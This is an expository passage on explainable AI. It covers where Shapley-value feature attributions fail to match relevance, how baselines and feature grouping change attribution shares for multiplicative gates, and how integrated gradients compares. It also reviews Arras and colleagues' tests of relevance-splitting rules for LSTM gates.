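*A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* also proves that the failures extend to larger functions. One construction takes two different functions $\kappa_1$ and $\kappa_2$ of the same inputs, where $\kappa_2$ outputs 1 whenever $\kappa_1$ does. A new input selects $\kappa_1$ when it is 0 and $\kappa_2$ when it is 1. When the new input is 1 and both functions output 0, that input is irrelevant but gets a non-zero score.

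The new input is irrelevant because any values of the other inputs that guarantee a 0 from $\kappa_2$ also guarantee a 0 from $\kappa_1$, so they are sufficient without it. But the average output of $\kappa_2$ is never lower than that of $\kappa_1$, and it is higher when all the other inputs are unknown. Setting the new input to select $\kappa_2$ therefore never lowers the payoff and sometimes raises it, so its Shapley value is positive. In the shut vault, the cashier's key likewise selects between a function that always outputs 0 and one that copies the manager's key.

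The proof gives a relevant input a score of zero by making it a selector between two copies of one function, each with its own inputs. In the chosen case, the two copies have identical input values and both output 1. Every set of players that the selector can join has a mirror image with the copies swapped, and the selector's marginal contributions to the two sets cancel. The selector is still relevant because, without it, the inputs of the copy it selects cannot guarantee the output. The two microphones are the smallest example.

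Such a proof gives little information about how common the failures are. With nine inputs, the second construction guarantees that at least 65,534 of the $2^{512}$ possible functions have the failure, but this is a loose lower bound.

### How often scores and relevance disagree

Huang and Marques-Silva computed exact scores for all 65,536 Boolean functions of four variables, at each of the 16 possible inputs.

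| Disagreement with relevance | Functions where it occurs at least once |
|---|---|
| An irrelevant feature has a non-zero score | 99.67% |
| An irrelevant feature has a larger score, ignoring sign, than a relevant one | 61.72% |
| A relevant feature scores zero | 11.90% |
| An irrelevant feature has a non-zero score while a relevant one scores zero | 3.96% |

These percentages count a function even if the failure occurs at just one of its 16 inputs. If we count each input of each function as a separate case, reversed rankings are much rarer, occurring in 105,184 of 1,048,576 cases, or about 10%.

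A random Boolean function may also have little in common with a trained model. The researchers therefore trained decision trees on six small benchmark datasets with six to ten binary features. The share of cases with a reversed ranking ranged from 3.1% to 59.4%. It was highest for mux6, a larger selector in which two inputs determine which of four others becomes the output. No relevant feature scored zero in any of these trees. So reversed rankings can be common in trained models, at least when the task is a logical rule, but we can't tell from these results how common they are in large models trained on messier data.

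The same experiments revealed a separate problem with SHAP, the most widely used software for computing such scores. SHAP usually approximates the scores, and its ranking of the features matched that of the exact Shapley values in only 3.53% of 3,200 cases. Its ranking may therefore be misleading when the exact one is not, or the reverse.

Huang and Marques-Silva conclude that Shapley values "will almost surely mislead human decision makers in some use cases". In *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability*, they add that the scores can persuade people to look at the wrong causes of a prediction. Their experiments compare scores with relevance and did not test what people conclude from the scores, but this effect is plausible, particularly if somebody has time to check only the top few features. Létoffé and colleagues formally define scores as misleading whenever the features with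 zero scores are not exactly the irrelevant features. By that definition, the cashier's score of 1/8 is misleading even to someone who understands exactly what it means.

### What the 1/8 measures

Suppose a guard learns the positions of the two keys one at a time, in random order. If the guard first learns that the cashier has turned a key, the chance that the vault is open rises from 1/4 to 1/2. If the guard already knows that the manager hasn't turned the other key, learning about the cashier's key changes nothing, because the chance stays at 0. The average of these two changes is the cashier's score, 1/8. The score correctly measures the effect of learning an unknown input, but it doesn't show whether turning the cashier's key back would change anything.

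The score does not violate the null-player axiom either, because the cashier's key can change the payoff from 1/4 to 1/2. But Huang and Marques-Silva point out that early work on these scores described the axiom as giving zero to any feature with no influence on the prediction. A reader of that description would reasonably expect a zero here, so it is fair to criticise the description, even though the calculation is right.

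The positive sign also carries some information. At (0, 0), the cashier's key scores −1/8 instead of +1/8. Opening the vault from there takes two changes, but from (0, 1) it takes only one, because the cashier's key is already turned. Huang and Marques-Silva object to this kind of reading because an irrelevant feature is never necessary for changing the output. Nobody has to touch the cashier's key, but turning the manager's key opens the vault only because the cashier's is already turned, and the relevance test does not reflect this.

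Sufficiency is also only one standard of relevance, and it doesn't always identify the parts that produced the output. When both microphones are live, the one switched off air counts as relevant because the output would be 1 whichever microphone was on air, but an engineer tracing the sound would say that it contributed nothing. *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures* (2025) also objects that Shapley values can give weight to irrelevant variables, but it defines the payoff as how well a set of variables predicts an outcome across a population. By that kind of standard, both keys matter, since knowing either one helps to predict whether the vault is open.

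### Changing the payoff function and keeping the axioms

In 2023, Huang and Marques-Silva thought it unlikely that a better definition of Shapley values could be both correct and efficient to compute. If a score were zero exactly for irrelevant features, computing it would also determine which features are relevant, and that problem is NP-complete even for a class of circuits where the usual scores are easy to compute. In 2024, Létoffé and colleagues accepted that their scores would be hard to compute. They kept the Shapley formula but changed the payoff function to 1 if a set of features is sufficient for the output and 0 if it isn't.

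The new score is provably zero exactly when a feature is irrelevant. Adding a feature to a sufficient set leaves it sufficient, so marginal contributions are never negative and cannot cancel. A feature therefore scores zero only if it never turns an insufficient set into a sufficient one, which means it belongs to no minimal sufficient set.

| Case | Scores with the average output as payoff | Scores with sufficiency as payoff |
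|---|---|---|
| AND at (0, 1) | −3/8, 1/8 | 1, 0 |
| AND at (0, 0) | −1/8, −1/8 | 1/2, 1/2 |
| AND at (1, 1) | 3/8, 3/8 | 1/2, 1/2 |
| Selector at (1, 0, 1) | −1/4, −3/8, 1/8 | 1/2, 1/2, 0 |
| Selector at (1, 1, 1) | 0, 3/8, 1/8 | 1/6, 2/3, 1/6 |

The cashier's key now gets zero and the manager's key gets all the credit. But the new scores don't reflect other differences. At (1, 1), both keys are needed to guarantee the output, and at (0, 0) either is enough, yet each key scores 1/2 in both cases, much as with open AND- and OR-gates. In the last row, the switch gets the same score as the microphone it blocks.

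Létoffé and colleagues also tried a milder change, in which the payoff is the probability that the output stays the same. On six small decision trees with more than two possible outputs, SHAP scores mismatched relevance 4 to 15 times per tree, and the modified scores had no mismatches. For a Boolean function, however, this payoff is either the average output or one minus it. At (0, 1), the change only reverses the signs of the scores, so the cashier's key gets −1/8 instead of 1/8.

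With the sufficiency payoff, computing exact scores is NP-hard for the circuits mentioned above. Létoffé and colleagues therefore estimate the scores with a tool, nuSHAP, that samples orders. For complex models, it checks sufficiency only against a sample of data, so "sufficient" means that the sample contains no counterexample. They compared its rankings with SHAP's on 11 datasets, using a measure of overlap that runs from 0 to 1 and gives most weight to the top features. The average overlap ranged from 0 for images of handwritten digits to 0.84 for a small dataset of iris flowers. They see essentially no correlation overall, which is hard to reconcile with the iris result. Disagreement between the tools doesn't show which is wrong, because they measure different things.

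The repair shows where the fault lies more precisely than the 2023 papers did. Létoffé and colleagues attribute the failures solely to the payoff functions that earlier researchers chose, and *The Explanation Game* (2025) repeats this diagnosis. The same axioms give the cashier's key 1/8 with one payoff and zero with another, so the axioms alone can't explain the credit. If the reader wants to know which inputs are relevant, the fault lies in averaging the output over unknown inputs.

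Létoffé and colleagues call for a reassessment of the most significant conclusions in the many publications that rely on SHAP. They quote a defence of the software that cites its role in discoveries published in leading journals, and rightly reply that popularity doesn't establish rigour. But a conclusion about average outputs can still be correct when the scores fail a test of sufficiency, so each conclusion would need checking against the question it was meant to settle.

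The new payoff, sufficiency, is clearly worse for some questions. In the taxi example, the Shapley values were 12 euros for distance and 5 for time. Under sufficiency, each scores 1/2 because both are needed to guarantee the exact fare, so the scores no longer show that distance added more to the bill.

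## A gate that multiplies: how the baseline and the list of inputs set the shares

A multiplicative gate works like a volume slider that can sit anywhere between closed and open. The sound in the room depends on both how far the slider is open and how loud the voice is. Shapley values often can't show which of the two was unusually large. Kumar and colleagues prove that when a model multiplies independent inputs that average zero, every input gets the same Shapley value, whatever its size.

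### Equal shares for unequal factors

Their model is the product of $d$ inputs, $f(x) = x_1 x_2 \cdots x_d$. The payoff is the average output when only the inputs in $S$ are known:

$$v(S) = E\Bigl[\prod_{j=1}^{d} X_j \,\Big|\, X_S = x_S\Bigr] = \prod_{j \in S} x_j \prod_{j \notin S} E[X_j].$$

The known inputs keep their actual values, so they factor out of the average. Because the inputs are independent, knowing some of them doesn't change the averages of the others, and the average of the product of the missing inputs is the product of their averages. Each of those averages is zero, so the payoff is zero if any input is missing. Only the full set can have a nonzero payoff, $v(N) = f(x)$. The game is therefore $f(x)$ times the unanimity game for all $d$ inputs, so each input's Shapley value is $f(x)/d$.

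Suppose there are three inputs, measured in standard deviations from their averages, with values of 0.5, 1 and 6. The output is their product, 3, and each input scores 1, even though the last is far more unusual than the other two. The equal scores are also a poor guide to the effects of small changes. Adding 1 to the first input raises the output by 6, while adding 1 to the last raises it by 0.5.

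Still, the inputs are alike in that resetting any of them to its average makes the output zero, and increasing any of them by 10% raises the output by 10%. The size of a number also depends on its units. Sun and Sundararajan (2011), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Multilinear Functions*, require that scores stay the same if somebody changes an input's units or zero point and adjusts the function to match. A rule that favoured numerically larger factors would break this requirement, since a length of 2 metres would get more credit if it were written as 200 centimetres. But this doesn't fully answer the objection, because an input that is six standard deviations from its average is unusual in any units.

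Kumar and colleagues compare the result with a crude rule that gives nothing to inputs with no effect and divides the total equally among the others. In the taxi example, this rule would give distance and time 8.50 euros each instead of 12 and 5. It satisfies every axiom except linearity, but nobody would use it to decide whether a shorter or a faster trip saves more money. They argue that, for a product, the Shapley value is just as uninformative about which input change would alter the output most.

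### One gate, several baselines

The equal split in this proof depends on absent inputs counting as zero. More generally, each absent input contributes a replacement factor, and *QuadraSHAP* calls the result a product game. If a gate $g$ and a signal $s$ have baselines $g_0$ and $s_0$, the four payoffs are $g_0 s_0$, $g s_0$, $g_0 s$ and $gs$. Averaging over the two orders gives the formula in Sun and Sundararajan's paper:

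$$\phi_g = (g - g_0)\,\frac{s + s_0}{2}, \qquad \phi_s = (s - s_0)\,\frac{g + g_0}{2}.$$

Each factor's score is its change from baseline times the midpoint between the other factor's baseline and actual values. The table applies this formula to a slider that is fully up, at 1, and a voice at level 4.

| Baseline slider | Baseline voice | Slider's score | Voice's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
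| 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| 0 | 4 | 4 | 0 |

The baseline output is zero in every row, so the scores always sum to 4. Every row describes the same equipment and the same sound, and only the comparison differs. With a silent baseline, the slider's share falls steadily from half to zero as its baseline moves from closed to its actual position.

Each row could mislead a reader who doesn't know the baseline. Equal scores suggest the slider and the voice do similar jobs. Scores of 1 and 3 suggest the voice matters three times as much, although losing either would silence the room. A reader might infer from scores of 0 and 4 that moving the slider would make no difference, and from 4 and 0 that the voice is irrelevant.

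Nonzero baselines can also give equal shares. With a baseline of 0.5 for the slider and 2 for the voice, each gets 1.5 in credit. The shares are equal whenever both baselines are the same fraction of their factors' actual values. The shares depend only on these fractions, so a large factor gets extra credit only if it is also large relative to its baseline.

Changing the baseline can even change the sign of an input's score. If the slider is halfway up and the voice is at 4, the slider scores +1 against a baseline of (0, 0) and −1 against (1, 0), because it lets some sound through compared with a closed slider and holds some back compared with an open one. Sarpong and Commey cite evidence from work on a related method, integrated gradients, that changing the baseline from zero to the average can reverse the sign for most of a model's features.

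In neural networks, it is easy to choose between these baselines without noticing. A gate often gets its value from a sigmoid, a function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The sigmoid turns 0 into 0.5, so setting its input to zero leaves the gate half open, while setting the gate's own value to zero closes it. Researchers might reasonably call either one a zero baseline. If the gate is almost fully open and the signal's baseline is zero, the gate gets half the credit when its baseline is closed and about a quarter when its baseline is half open.

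Sundararajan and Najmi think it is useful to be able to choose the baseline. When a bank refuses a loan, the applicant may want to know only about things they can change. The bank can set the baseline to the applicant's own values for features they can't change, such as age, so that those features score zero. The slider scores zero in the third row for the same reason. But a zero for age doesn't mean that the model ignores age, and an auditor looking for age discrimination would learn nothing from it. Sundararajan and Najmi acknowledge that scores that depend on a baseline take readers extra work to interpret.

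Sarpong and Commey think baseline dependence is a failure only if researchers don't state their baseline, or if they present the resulting scores as canonical. Otherwise, scores from different baselines are answers to different questions. This is fair to the method, but stating the baseline helps only if readers can work out its consequences. "The gate's baseline is 1" is a complete disclosure, but many people would not realise that this baseline guarantees the gate a score of zero.

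Some problems come with a natural baseline, such as last quarter's values. Sun and Sundararajan imagine a company whose spending on a foreign good is the amount bought times the price times the exchange rate. From one quarter to the next, the amount goes from 4 to 5, the price from 1 to 12, and the exchange rate from 1 to 1.5, so spending rises by 86, from 4 to 90. The three leave-one-out effects are 18, 82.5 and 30, which add up to 130.5. The Shapley values are about 8.6, 62.3 and 15.1, which add up to 86. The factors get very different shares because they changed by very different proportions. If one department controls the amount and another negotiates the price, the company has a reasonable basis for assigning responsibility.

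### How the inputs are listed

Even with a fixed baseline, we must still choose what counts as one player. Suppose a slider $g$ controls the volume of four voices $s_1, \dots, s_4$, so the output is $g(s_1 + s_2 + s_3 + s_4)$. Every input is 1, and every baseline value is 0. The output of 4 is the sum of four products, each worth 1, and the slider gets half of each. It therefore scores 2, and each voice scores 0.5. If we treat the four voices as a single player, that player scores 2, the same as the slider.

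With the longer list, the slider scores far higher than any single voice. That ranking is correct for choosing one thing to switch off, since closing the slider removes 4 units of sound and silencing one voice removes 1. But it doesn't mean that the slider matters more than all the voices together, or that it supplied more of what people heard. With a hundred voices, the slider would score 50 and each voice would still score 0.5. A chart of the most important inputs would show the slider far above everything else, mainly because the voices' credit is split across a hundred entries.

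Adding gates instead lowers the signal's share. In a recording studio, a voice at level 4 might pass through three sliders in a row, all fully up. The output is $g_1 g_2 g_3 s = 4$, and each of the four players scores 1, so the voice's share is a quarter, compared with a half when there is only one slider. The sound is the same in both cases, and silencing the voice would still remove all of it, so the smaller share doesn't mean the voice matters less. Treating the three sliders as one player brings the voice's share back to a half.

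Duplicating an input also changes the shares. Kumar and colleagues consider a dataset in which one column is an exact copy of another, using the conditional payoff function. We can apply their example to a gate and a signal that are independent and average zero. Without a copy, each gets half the output. If the signal is copied, knowing either copy is as good as knowing both, so the gate adds the full output unless it joins first. It joins second or third in two thirds of the orders, so it gets two thirds of the output. Each copy of the signal adds the output only if the gate joins first and that copy joins second, which happens in one order out of six. The two copies together therefore get only a third of the credit, although the model's predictions haven't changed.

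Kumar and colleagues point out that this could affect fairness audits. One column might be a protected characteristic and the other a harmless-looking variable that matches it perfectly. Auditors who included both columns would report different numbers from auditors who included only one, even if neither group made an arithmetic mistake.

Grouping can reverse the sign of a score. Sun and Sundararajan give the example of an advertiser who pays for clicks on ads in search results and on other websites.

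| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Cost per search click | $1 | $2 |
| Search clicks | 100 | 100 |
| Cost per click on other websites | $0.01 | $0.02 |
| Clicks on other websites | 100 | 10,000 |
| Average cost per click | $0.505 | $0.0396 |

Total spending rises by $299, from $101 to $400. If the players are the average cost per click and the total number of clicks, the cost per click scores about −$2,397 and the clicks score about +$2,696. Both ad prices doubled, and the average fell only because the advertiser now gets mostly cheap clicks. If we calculate scores separately for the two kinds of ad and add them up, the cost per click scores +$150.50 and the clicks score +$148.50. Sun and Sundararajan prefer the separate calculation, which seems right if the advertiser wants to know the effect of higher prices.

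Hwang, Bell and colleagues (2025), in *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation*, found that common data preparation steps, such as grouping a continuous variable into ranges, can also substantially change the scores for a trained model, even if the model stays the same. In *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026), researchers replaced people's ages with a representative value for each range. The predicted class changed in only 0.8% to 5.8% of cases, but the SHAP score changed materially in a large majority of cases. Unlike relisting the players, this replacement slightly changes the age the model receives. The numerical output, which the scores divide, can also change while the predicted class stays the same.

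### Moving gradually from the baseline to the input

A Shapley calculation switches each input from its baseline to its actual value in one step. The Aumann-Shapley method, which machine-learning researchers call integrated gradients, moves all the inputs together along a straight line. At each point it measures how sensitive the output is to each input, and it adds up the resulting changes:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\bigl(x' + t(x - x')\bigr)\,dt.$$

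Here $x'$ is the baseline and $t$ is the fraction of the way travelled. These scores also sum to the change in output.

For a plain product, integrated gradients gives the same shares as the Shapley value. As the slider moves from 0 to 1 and the voice from 0 to 4, the voice is at $4t$ when they are a fraction $t of the way along, so the slider gets $\int_0^1 4t\,dt = 2$, which is also its Shapley value. Sun and Sundararajan prove that the two methods agree for every pair of baseline and input exactly when the function is a sum of terms that each either depend on a single variable or are a product in which no variable appears more than once. A researcher who distrusts the Shapley value for a multiplicative gate therefore won't get a different answer from integrated gradients with the same baseline.

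The methods differ for $x^2 y$. With both inputs at 1 and a baseline of zero, the Shapley value is 1/2 for each. Integrated gradients gives

$$\mathrm{IG}_x = \int_0^1 2t \cdot t\,dt = \tfrac{2}{3}, \qquad \mathrm{IG}_y = \int_0^1 t^2\,dt = \tfrac{1}{3}.$$

This again depends on how we list the players. If we write the function as $x \cdot x \cdot y$ and treat each factor as a player, each gets a Shapley value of 1/3, so $x$ gets 2/3 in total. Sundararajan and Najmi explain that, more generally, if the function is smooth and we divide each input's change from the baseline into many small steps, treating every step as a player, the Shapley values approach integrated gradients as the steps get smaller.

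Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Distributing Synergy Functions*, use a more extreme example, $x_1^{100} x_2$, where both inputs are 2 and the baseline is zero. The Shapley value gives each input half of the output, while integrated gradients divides it in proportion to the exponents, giving 100/101 to $x_1$ and 1/101 to $x_2$. They consider the equal split unsophisticated and intuitively wrong, since we know how the function works. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) combines this proportional rule with a continuity condition to single out integrated gradients from a class of related methods.

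The proportional split is clearly more informative about small changes. Increasing $x_1$ by 1% multiplies the output by about 2.7, while increasing $x_2$ by 1% raises it by 1%. But the equal split is at least as good for showing what happens when an input returns to its baseline, because resetting either input removes the whole output. With a baseline of zero, integrated gradients gives $x$ two thirds of $x^2 y$ whether $x$ is 1 or 1,000, so a factor's share doesn't depend on its size.

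The difference between Shapley values and integrated gradients can matter when a sigmoid computes the gate's value. Suppose the sigmoid's input rises from 0 to 10, which opens the gate from 0.5 to almost 1, while the signal rises from 0 to 4. The Shapley values are about 1 for the gate's input and 3 for the signal, while integrated gradients gives about 0.28 and 3.72. Integrated gradients gives the gate's input little credit because, along the straight line from the baseline, the gate does most of its opening early, when the signal is still small.

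Sundararajan and Najmi also compare the methods on the minimum of two numbers. With inputs of 5 and 1 and a baseline of zero, integrated gradients gives all the credit to the 1, which is the limiting input. They report Shapley values of 2.5 and −1.5, but their own definition gives 0.5 each, because the minimum is zero whenever either input is at its baseline. Their figures would be right if an absent input were dropped from the comparison, so that the 5 alone had a payoff of 5. Both ways of treating an absent input are plausible, but the second input gets positive credit under one and negative credit under the other.

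### Whether a product has shares to find

Anyone arguing about the correct split assumes that there is one. Biologists debated a similar assumption long before anyone applied Shapley values to machine learning. In *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes*, first published in 1974, the geneticist Lewontin (2006) argues that when causes interact, it is conceptually impossible to say how much each contributed to a single event. If two people lay bricks, we can count the bricks each has laid. But if one person mixes the mortar and the other lays the bricks, it would be absurd to measure who contributed more by comparing the volume of mortar with the volume of brick. Lewontin thinks it is just as absurd to say how many inches of a man's height come from his genes.

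Biologists often asked instead what causes differences within a population. Analysis of variance divides these differences into parts associated with genes, the environment and their interaction. Lewontin objects that the answer depends on the population as well as the biology.

For example, suppose a plant's height is a seed factor times a soil factor. The two factors vary independently, and each is equally likely to be 1 or 3. The variance of the heights, a measure of how much they differ, is 9. The seeds contribute 4, the soil 4 and their interaction 1. In a richer field, where the soil factor is equally likely to be 9 or 11, the variance is 105 and the seeds contribute 100. Their share has risen from 44% to 95%, although the seeds and the formula for height are the same. If both factors averaged zero, all the variance would be interaction, just as the whole output was in Kumar and colleagues'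 proof.

The shares are also a poor guide to the effects of an intervention. If a gardener in the first field gives every plant a soil factor of 3, the soil no longer varies, but the heights become 3 and 9, so their variance is still 9. Lewontin notes that removing a source of variation can even increase the total variance. He was particularly concerned that people took a high heritability, the share of variance associated with genes, to mean that changing the environment would have little effect. A trait can have a heritability of 1 and still change completely in a new environment, which is why doctors can treat some inherited disorders of metabolism.

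Lewontin recommends studying the norm of reaction, the outcome for each combination of genotype and environment. For a gate, this would be the output for each combination of gate and signal values. He makes an exception for causes whose effects add up, as in the taxi fare example, because the differences between genotypes are then the same in every environment.

In *Apportioning causal responsibility* (2010), the philosopher Elliott Sober starts by asking whether a particle's acceleration is due more to gravity or to electricity. Classical physics can answer this because it has one law for the gravitational force and another for the electrical force, so we can calculate each separately. We can't separate the contributions of the signal and the gate this way when they multiply, because an open gate with no signal and a signal with the gate closed both produce zero.

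This is a strong argument against treating the shares as facts about the computation that a better method would discover, but a weaker one against using them for a stated purpose. Northcott (2006), in *Causal efficacy and the analysis of variance*, reports wide agreement that it makes no sense to give either genes or environment particular credit for one individual's trait, but allows that one of them may account for more of the variation in a population. Variation is about differences, and a Shapley value with a stated baseline also measures differences. The two builders may also have to divide a payment of 1,000 euros, and if neither could have built any of the wall alone, they can sensibly agree on half each without believing that half the wall is mortar.

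Lewontin ends by suggesting that biologists stop "the endless search for better methods of estimating useless quantities". Whether the quantities are useless depends on what people do with them. One of Sun and Sundararajan's examples is investment managers, whose results depend on how much they put into each type of asset and the return they get from it. Suppose a standard portfolio has 40 euros in shares that return 5%, while a manager puts in 60 euros and gets 10%. The manager earns 6 euros, compared with 2 for the standard portfolio. The usual analysis attributes 1 euro of the difference to the larger investment, 2 euros to the better return and 1 euro to the two together. The Shapley value splits that last euro equally, so the larger investment gets 1.50 euros and the better return gets 2.50.

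Sun and Sundararajan consider the separate joint term necessary in the usual analysis but say it yields no insight. The term is a nuisance for someone who has to divide a bonus between two departments, but it may be the most useful of the three numbers for understanding a gate, because it measures what the two factors add only when they change together.

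## Gates in a recurrent network: two tasks that call for opposite splits

Even if there is no correct way to divide credit for a product between its factors, relevance propagation has to divide it at every multiplication. In 2019, researchers compared several rules for this in long short-term memory networks (LSTMs), then the standard networks for language. The rule that worked best on one task gave the gate no credit, but on another task it missed an event on which the whole reward depended.

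### Four ways to divide one product

At each step of a sequence, an LSTM adds a product to each of its memory cells:

$$p = \operatorname{sigm}(z_g) \cdot \tanh(z_s).$$

Here $z_g$ and $z_s$ are weighted sums of the current input and the network's previous outputs. The sigmoid turns $z_g$ into a gate $g$ between 0 and 1, and the hyperbolic tangent turns $z_s$ into a signal $s$ between −1 and 1.

In *Explaining and Interpreting LSTMs*, Arras and colleagues compare four rules for dividing the product's relevance $R$. The last two columns show each rule's result for a gate of 0.9 and a signal of −0.6, assuming that $R$ equals the product, −0.54.

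| Rule | Gate gets | Signal gets | Gate, example | Signal, example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signal-take-all | $0$ | $R$ | 0 | −0.54 |
| Proportional | $\frac{g}{g+s}R$ | $\frac{s}{g+s}R$ | −1.62 | 1.08 |
| Absolute-value | $\frac{\lvert g\rvert}{\lvert g\rvert+\lvert s\rvert}R$ | $\frac{\lvert s\rvert}{\lvert g\rvert+\lvert s\rvert}R$ | −0.324 | −0.216 |
| Equal-split | $\frac{1}{2}R$ | $\frac{1}{2}R$ | −0.27 | −0.27 |

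The proportional rule gives poor scores when the gate and the signal nearly cancel. In the example, both scores are larger than the amount the rule divides, and the signal gets a positive score even though it makes the product negative. For a network that classifies film reviews, Arras and colleagues needed a stabilising constant of 0.2 for this rule, compared with 0.001 for the others.

For a single product, two of these rules match the Shapley values in the slider and voice example. With both baselines at zero, each factor got half the credit, as under the equal-split rule. With the slider's baseline at its actual value, the voice got all the credit, as under signal-take-all. Choosing between these two rules therefore means choosing whether the gate's baseline is closed (equal-split) or its actual value (signal-take-all), and both choices are compatible with the axioms.

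This equivalence holds for a single product, but an LSTM chains many products together. At each step, a forget gate multiplies the contents of a memory cell. A value that stays in memory for ten steps passes through ten gates, and halving its relevance at each one leaves it with less than a thousandth of the total. If all eleven factors were treated as one product with zero baselines, the value's Shapley share would be one eleventh.

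### The Taylor argument for giving the gate nothing

Signal-take-all began with an intuition about what gates are for, and Arras and colleagues add a mathematical argument. They treat the product's relevance as a function of the two weighted sums,

$$\hat R(z_g, z_s) = \operatorname{sigm}(z_g)\cdot\tanh(z_s)\cdot c,$$

where $c$ is a constant. They then find the nearest point where this function is zero, and use a Taylor expansion to divide the difference between that point and the actual case. The expansion's first-order terms multiply each variable's change by the function's slope at the zero point.

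A sigmoid is never exactly zero, so the function is zero only where $z_s = 0$. The nearest such point leaves $z_g$ unchanged. The two terms are therefore

$$R_g = \operatorname{sigm}'(z_g)\cdot\tanh(0)\cdot c\cdot(z_g - z_g) = 0, \qquad R_s = \operatorname{sigm}(z_g)\cdot c\cdot z_s.$$

The gate gets nothing, but the signal's term is only approximately the amount to be divided, because it contains $z_s$ instead of $\tanh(z_s)$. At $z_s = 2$, the hyperbolic tangent is about 0.96, so the term is roughly twice as large as it should be. Arras and colleagues acknowledge this mismatch and note that it disappears in networks without the hyperbolic tangent.

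The zero point acts as a baseline, the same one that makes signal-take-all a Shapley split. The argument for it is that a sigmoid can't reach zero, which seems a weak reason to ignore the gate. A gate at 0.001 blocks 99.9% of the signal. If it then opened to 0.9, it would account for nearly all of the change in the output but would still get no credit under this argument.

A different expansion point also gives a different rule. Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues (2018), in *RUDDER*, introduced the equal-split rule for LSTMs but preferred a version of the proportional one. They expand the product of two positive factors, $x_1 x_2$, around the point $(a, a)$. The first-order terms are $a(x_1 - a)$ and $a(x_2 - a)$, so the first factor's share of their sum is

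$$\frac{x_1 - a}{x_1 + x_2 - 2a}.$$

As $a$ approaches zero, this becomes $x_1/(x_1+x_2)$, the proportional rule. The Taylor expansion therefore doesn't give a unique way to divide a product, because the split depends on where the expansion starts. Arjona-Medina and colleagues also warn that using gates without giving them relevance "may lead to inconsistencies".

### Adding and subtracting two numbers

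Arras, Osman and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating Recurrent Neural Network Explanations*, tested the rules on arithmetic, where the right answer is known. Each step of the input has two slots, one holding a number and the other a zero. The number is in the first slot at two steps and in the second slot at all the others. Depending on the task, the network has to add the two numbers in the first slot or subtract the later from the earlier, and ignore the rest.

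For each task, the researchers trained 50 networks, each with one memory cell and 17 adjustable parameters. They computed scores on 2,500 test sequences of 13 or 14 numbers, which the networks solved almost perfectly. A good method should give each of the two numbers a score that rises in line with its value, or falls in line with it if the number is being subtracted, and should give every other number a score of zero. The table shows averages over the 50 networks, in per cent.

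| Task and rule | Correlation with first number | Correlation with second number | Share of relevance on the two numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Addition** (ideal) | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Signal-take-all | 99.995 | 99.995 | 99.95 |
| Equal-split | 29.0 | 51.5 | 54.1 |
| Absolute-value | 7.0 | 12.4 | 18.0 |
| Proportional | 0.8 | 10.1 | 18.1 |
| **Subtraction** (ideal) | 100 | −100 | 100 |
| Signal-take-all | 98.5 | −99.3 | 99.3 |
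| Equal-split | 7.7 | −28.9 | 42.3 |
| Absolute-value | 1.2 | −23.0 | 15.1 |
| Proportional | 3.1 | −8.4 | 15.0 |

Signal-take-all is nearly perfect on both tasks. The proportional and absolute-value rules are hardly better than spreading relevance evenly over the whole sequence, which would put about 15% on the two numbers. The equal-split rule does better but still puts about half the relevance on numbers that the network ignores. A reader of those scores would wrongly conclude that the ignored numbers influenced the answer.

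Repeated halving may be part of the reason. The first number stays in memory longer than the second, and in both tasks its equal-split scores correlate less with its value. Arras and colleagues did not test this explanation.

Like signal-take-all, multiplying each input by the output's sensitivity to it, including effects through the gates, passed the test. Its correlations were nearly 100% on addition and about 98% and −99% on subtraction. Setting each number to zero and measuring the change in the output worked for addition, but for subtraction the two relevant numbers accounted for only 25% of the total effect. Arras and colleagues suspect that the networks behave oddly when a number is missing, because every training example contained two. Leave-one-out effects can therefore also be misleading if removing an input creates a case unlike any in the training data.

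The test's design somewhat favours signal-take-all. The original adding problem uses explicit markers to show which numbers to add. Arras and colleagues left these out because it was unclear how much relevance a marker should get. But a marker acts as a gate, since it determines which numbers are added. The test therefore avoids the kind of input on which the rules would probably disagree most.

Signal-take-all also got worse when the researchers gave the networks more memory cells. They suggest that the gates may then store the numbers' values too, and note that this can also happen on addition when all the numbers are positive. A sigmoid gate is always positive, so it can easily represent positive numbers but not negative ones. The network could keep the signal constant and let the gate rise with the number. Their product would still carry the number, but signal-take-all would assign all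 its relevance to the signal, which would be the same for every number.

### Removing words from film reviews

The next test used a network that *Explaining Recurrent Neural Network Predictions in Sentiment Analysis* had already examined. The network sorts sentences from film reviews into five classes, from very negative to very positive, and gets 46.3% of them right. Arras and colleagues took 1,849 sentences of at least ten words, scored each word's relevance to the correct class, and removed up to three words per sentence.

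If the network had classified a sentence correctly, they removed the most relevant words first, which should make accuracy fall quickly. If it had misclassified the sentence, they started with the words that counted most against the correct class, which should make accuracy rise. They scaled the results so that removing random words scores 0 and ranking words by how much the predicted probability changes when each one is blanked out scores 100.

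| Rule | Correctly classified sentences | Misclassified sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Signal-take-all | 97 | 49 |
| Proportional | 15 | 11 |
| Absolute-value | −1 | −1 |
| Equal-split | −3 | 3 |

The equal-split rule was no better than chance at finding the words that mattered. The test favours scores that resemble the effect of deleting a word, so a method that measures something else might do badly without being wrong. But that is a weak defence of a ranking that looks random, especially since the rule had also failed on arithmetic.

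*Evaluating neural network explanation methods using hybrid documents and morphological agreement* (2018) also treats LSTM gates as weights that get no relevance, partly because earlier work reported poor results when gates received some. Arras and colleagues report that relevance propagation with this rule was among the best methods in that paper on a grammar task, where the scores should pick out the subject that determines a verb's form. The comparison did not include the proportional rule.

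A word that modifies another word can still receive relevance when the gates receive none. Arras and colleagues collected 213 two-word phrases like "not good" that the network rated as negative. With signal-take-all, the negation scored 2.5 on average for the negative class, and the positive word scored −1.4. In a standard LSTM, the signal at each step depends on the network's previous outputs as well as the current word. An earlier "not" can therefore affect a later signal directly, and relevance can flow back to it without passing through a gate.

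### The moneybag

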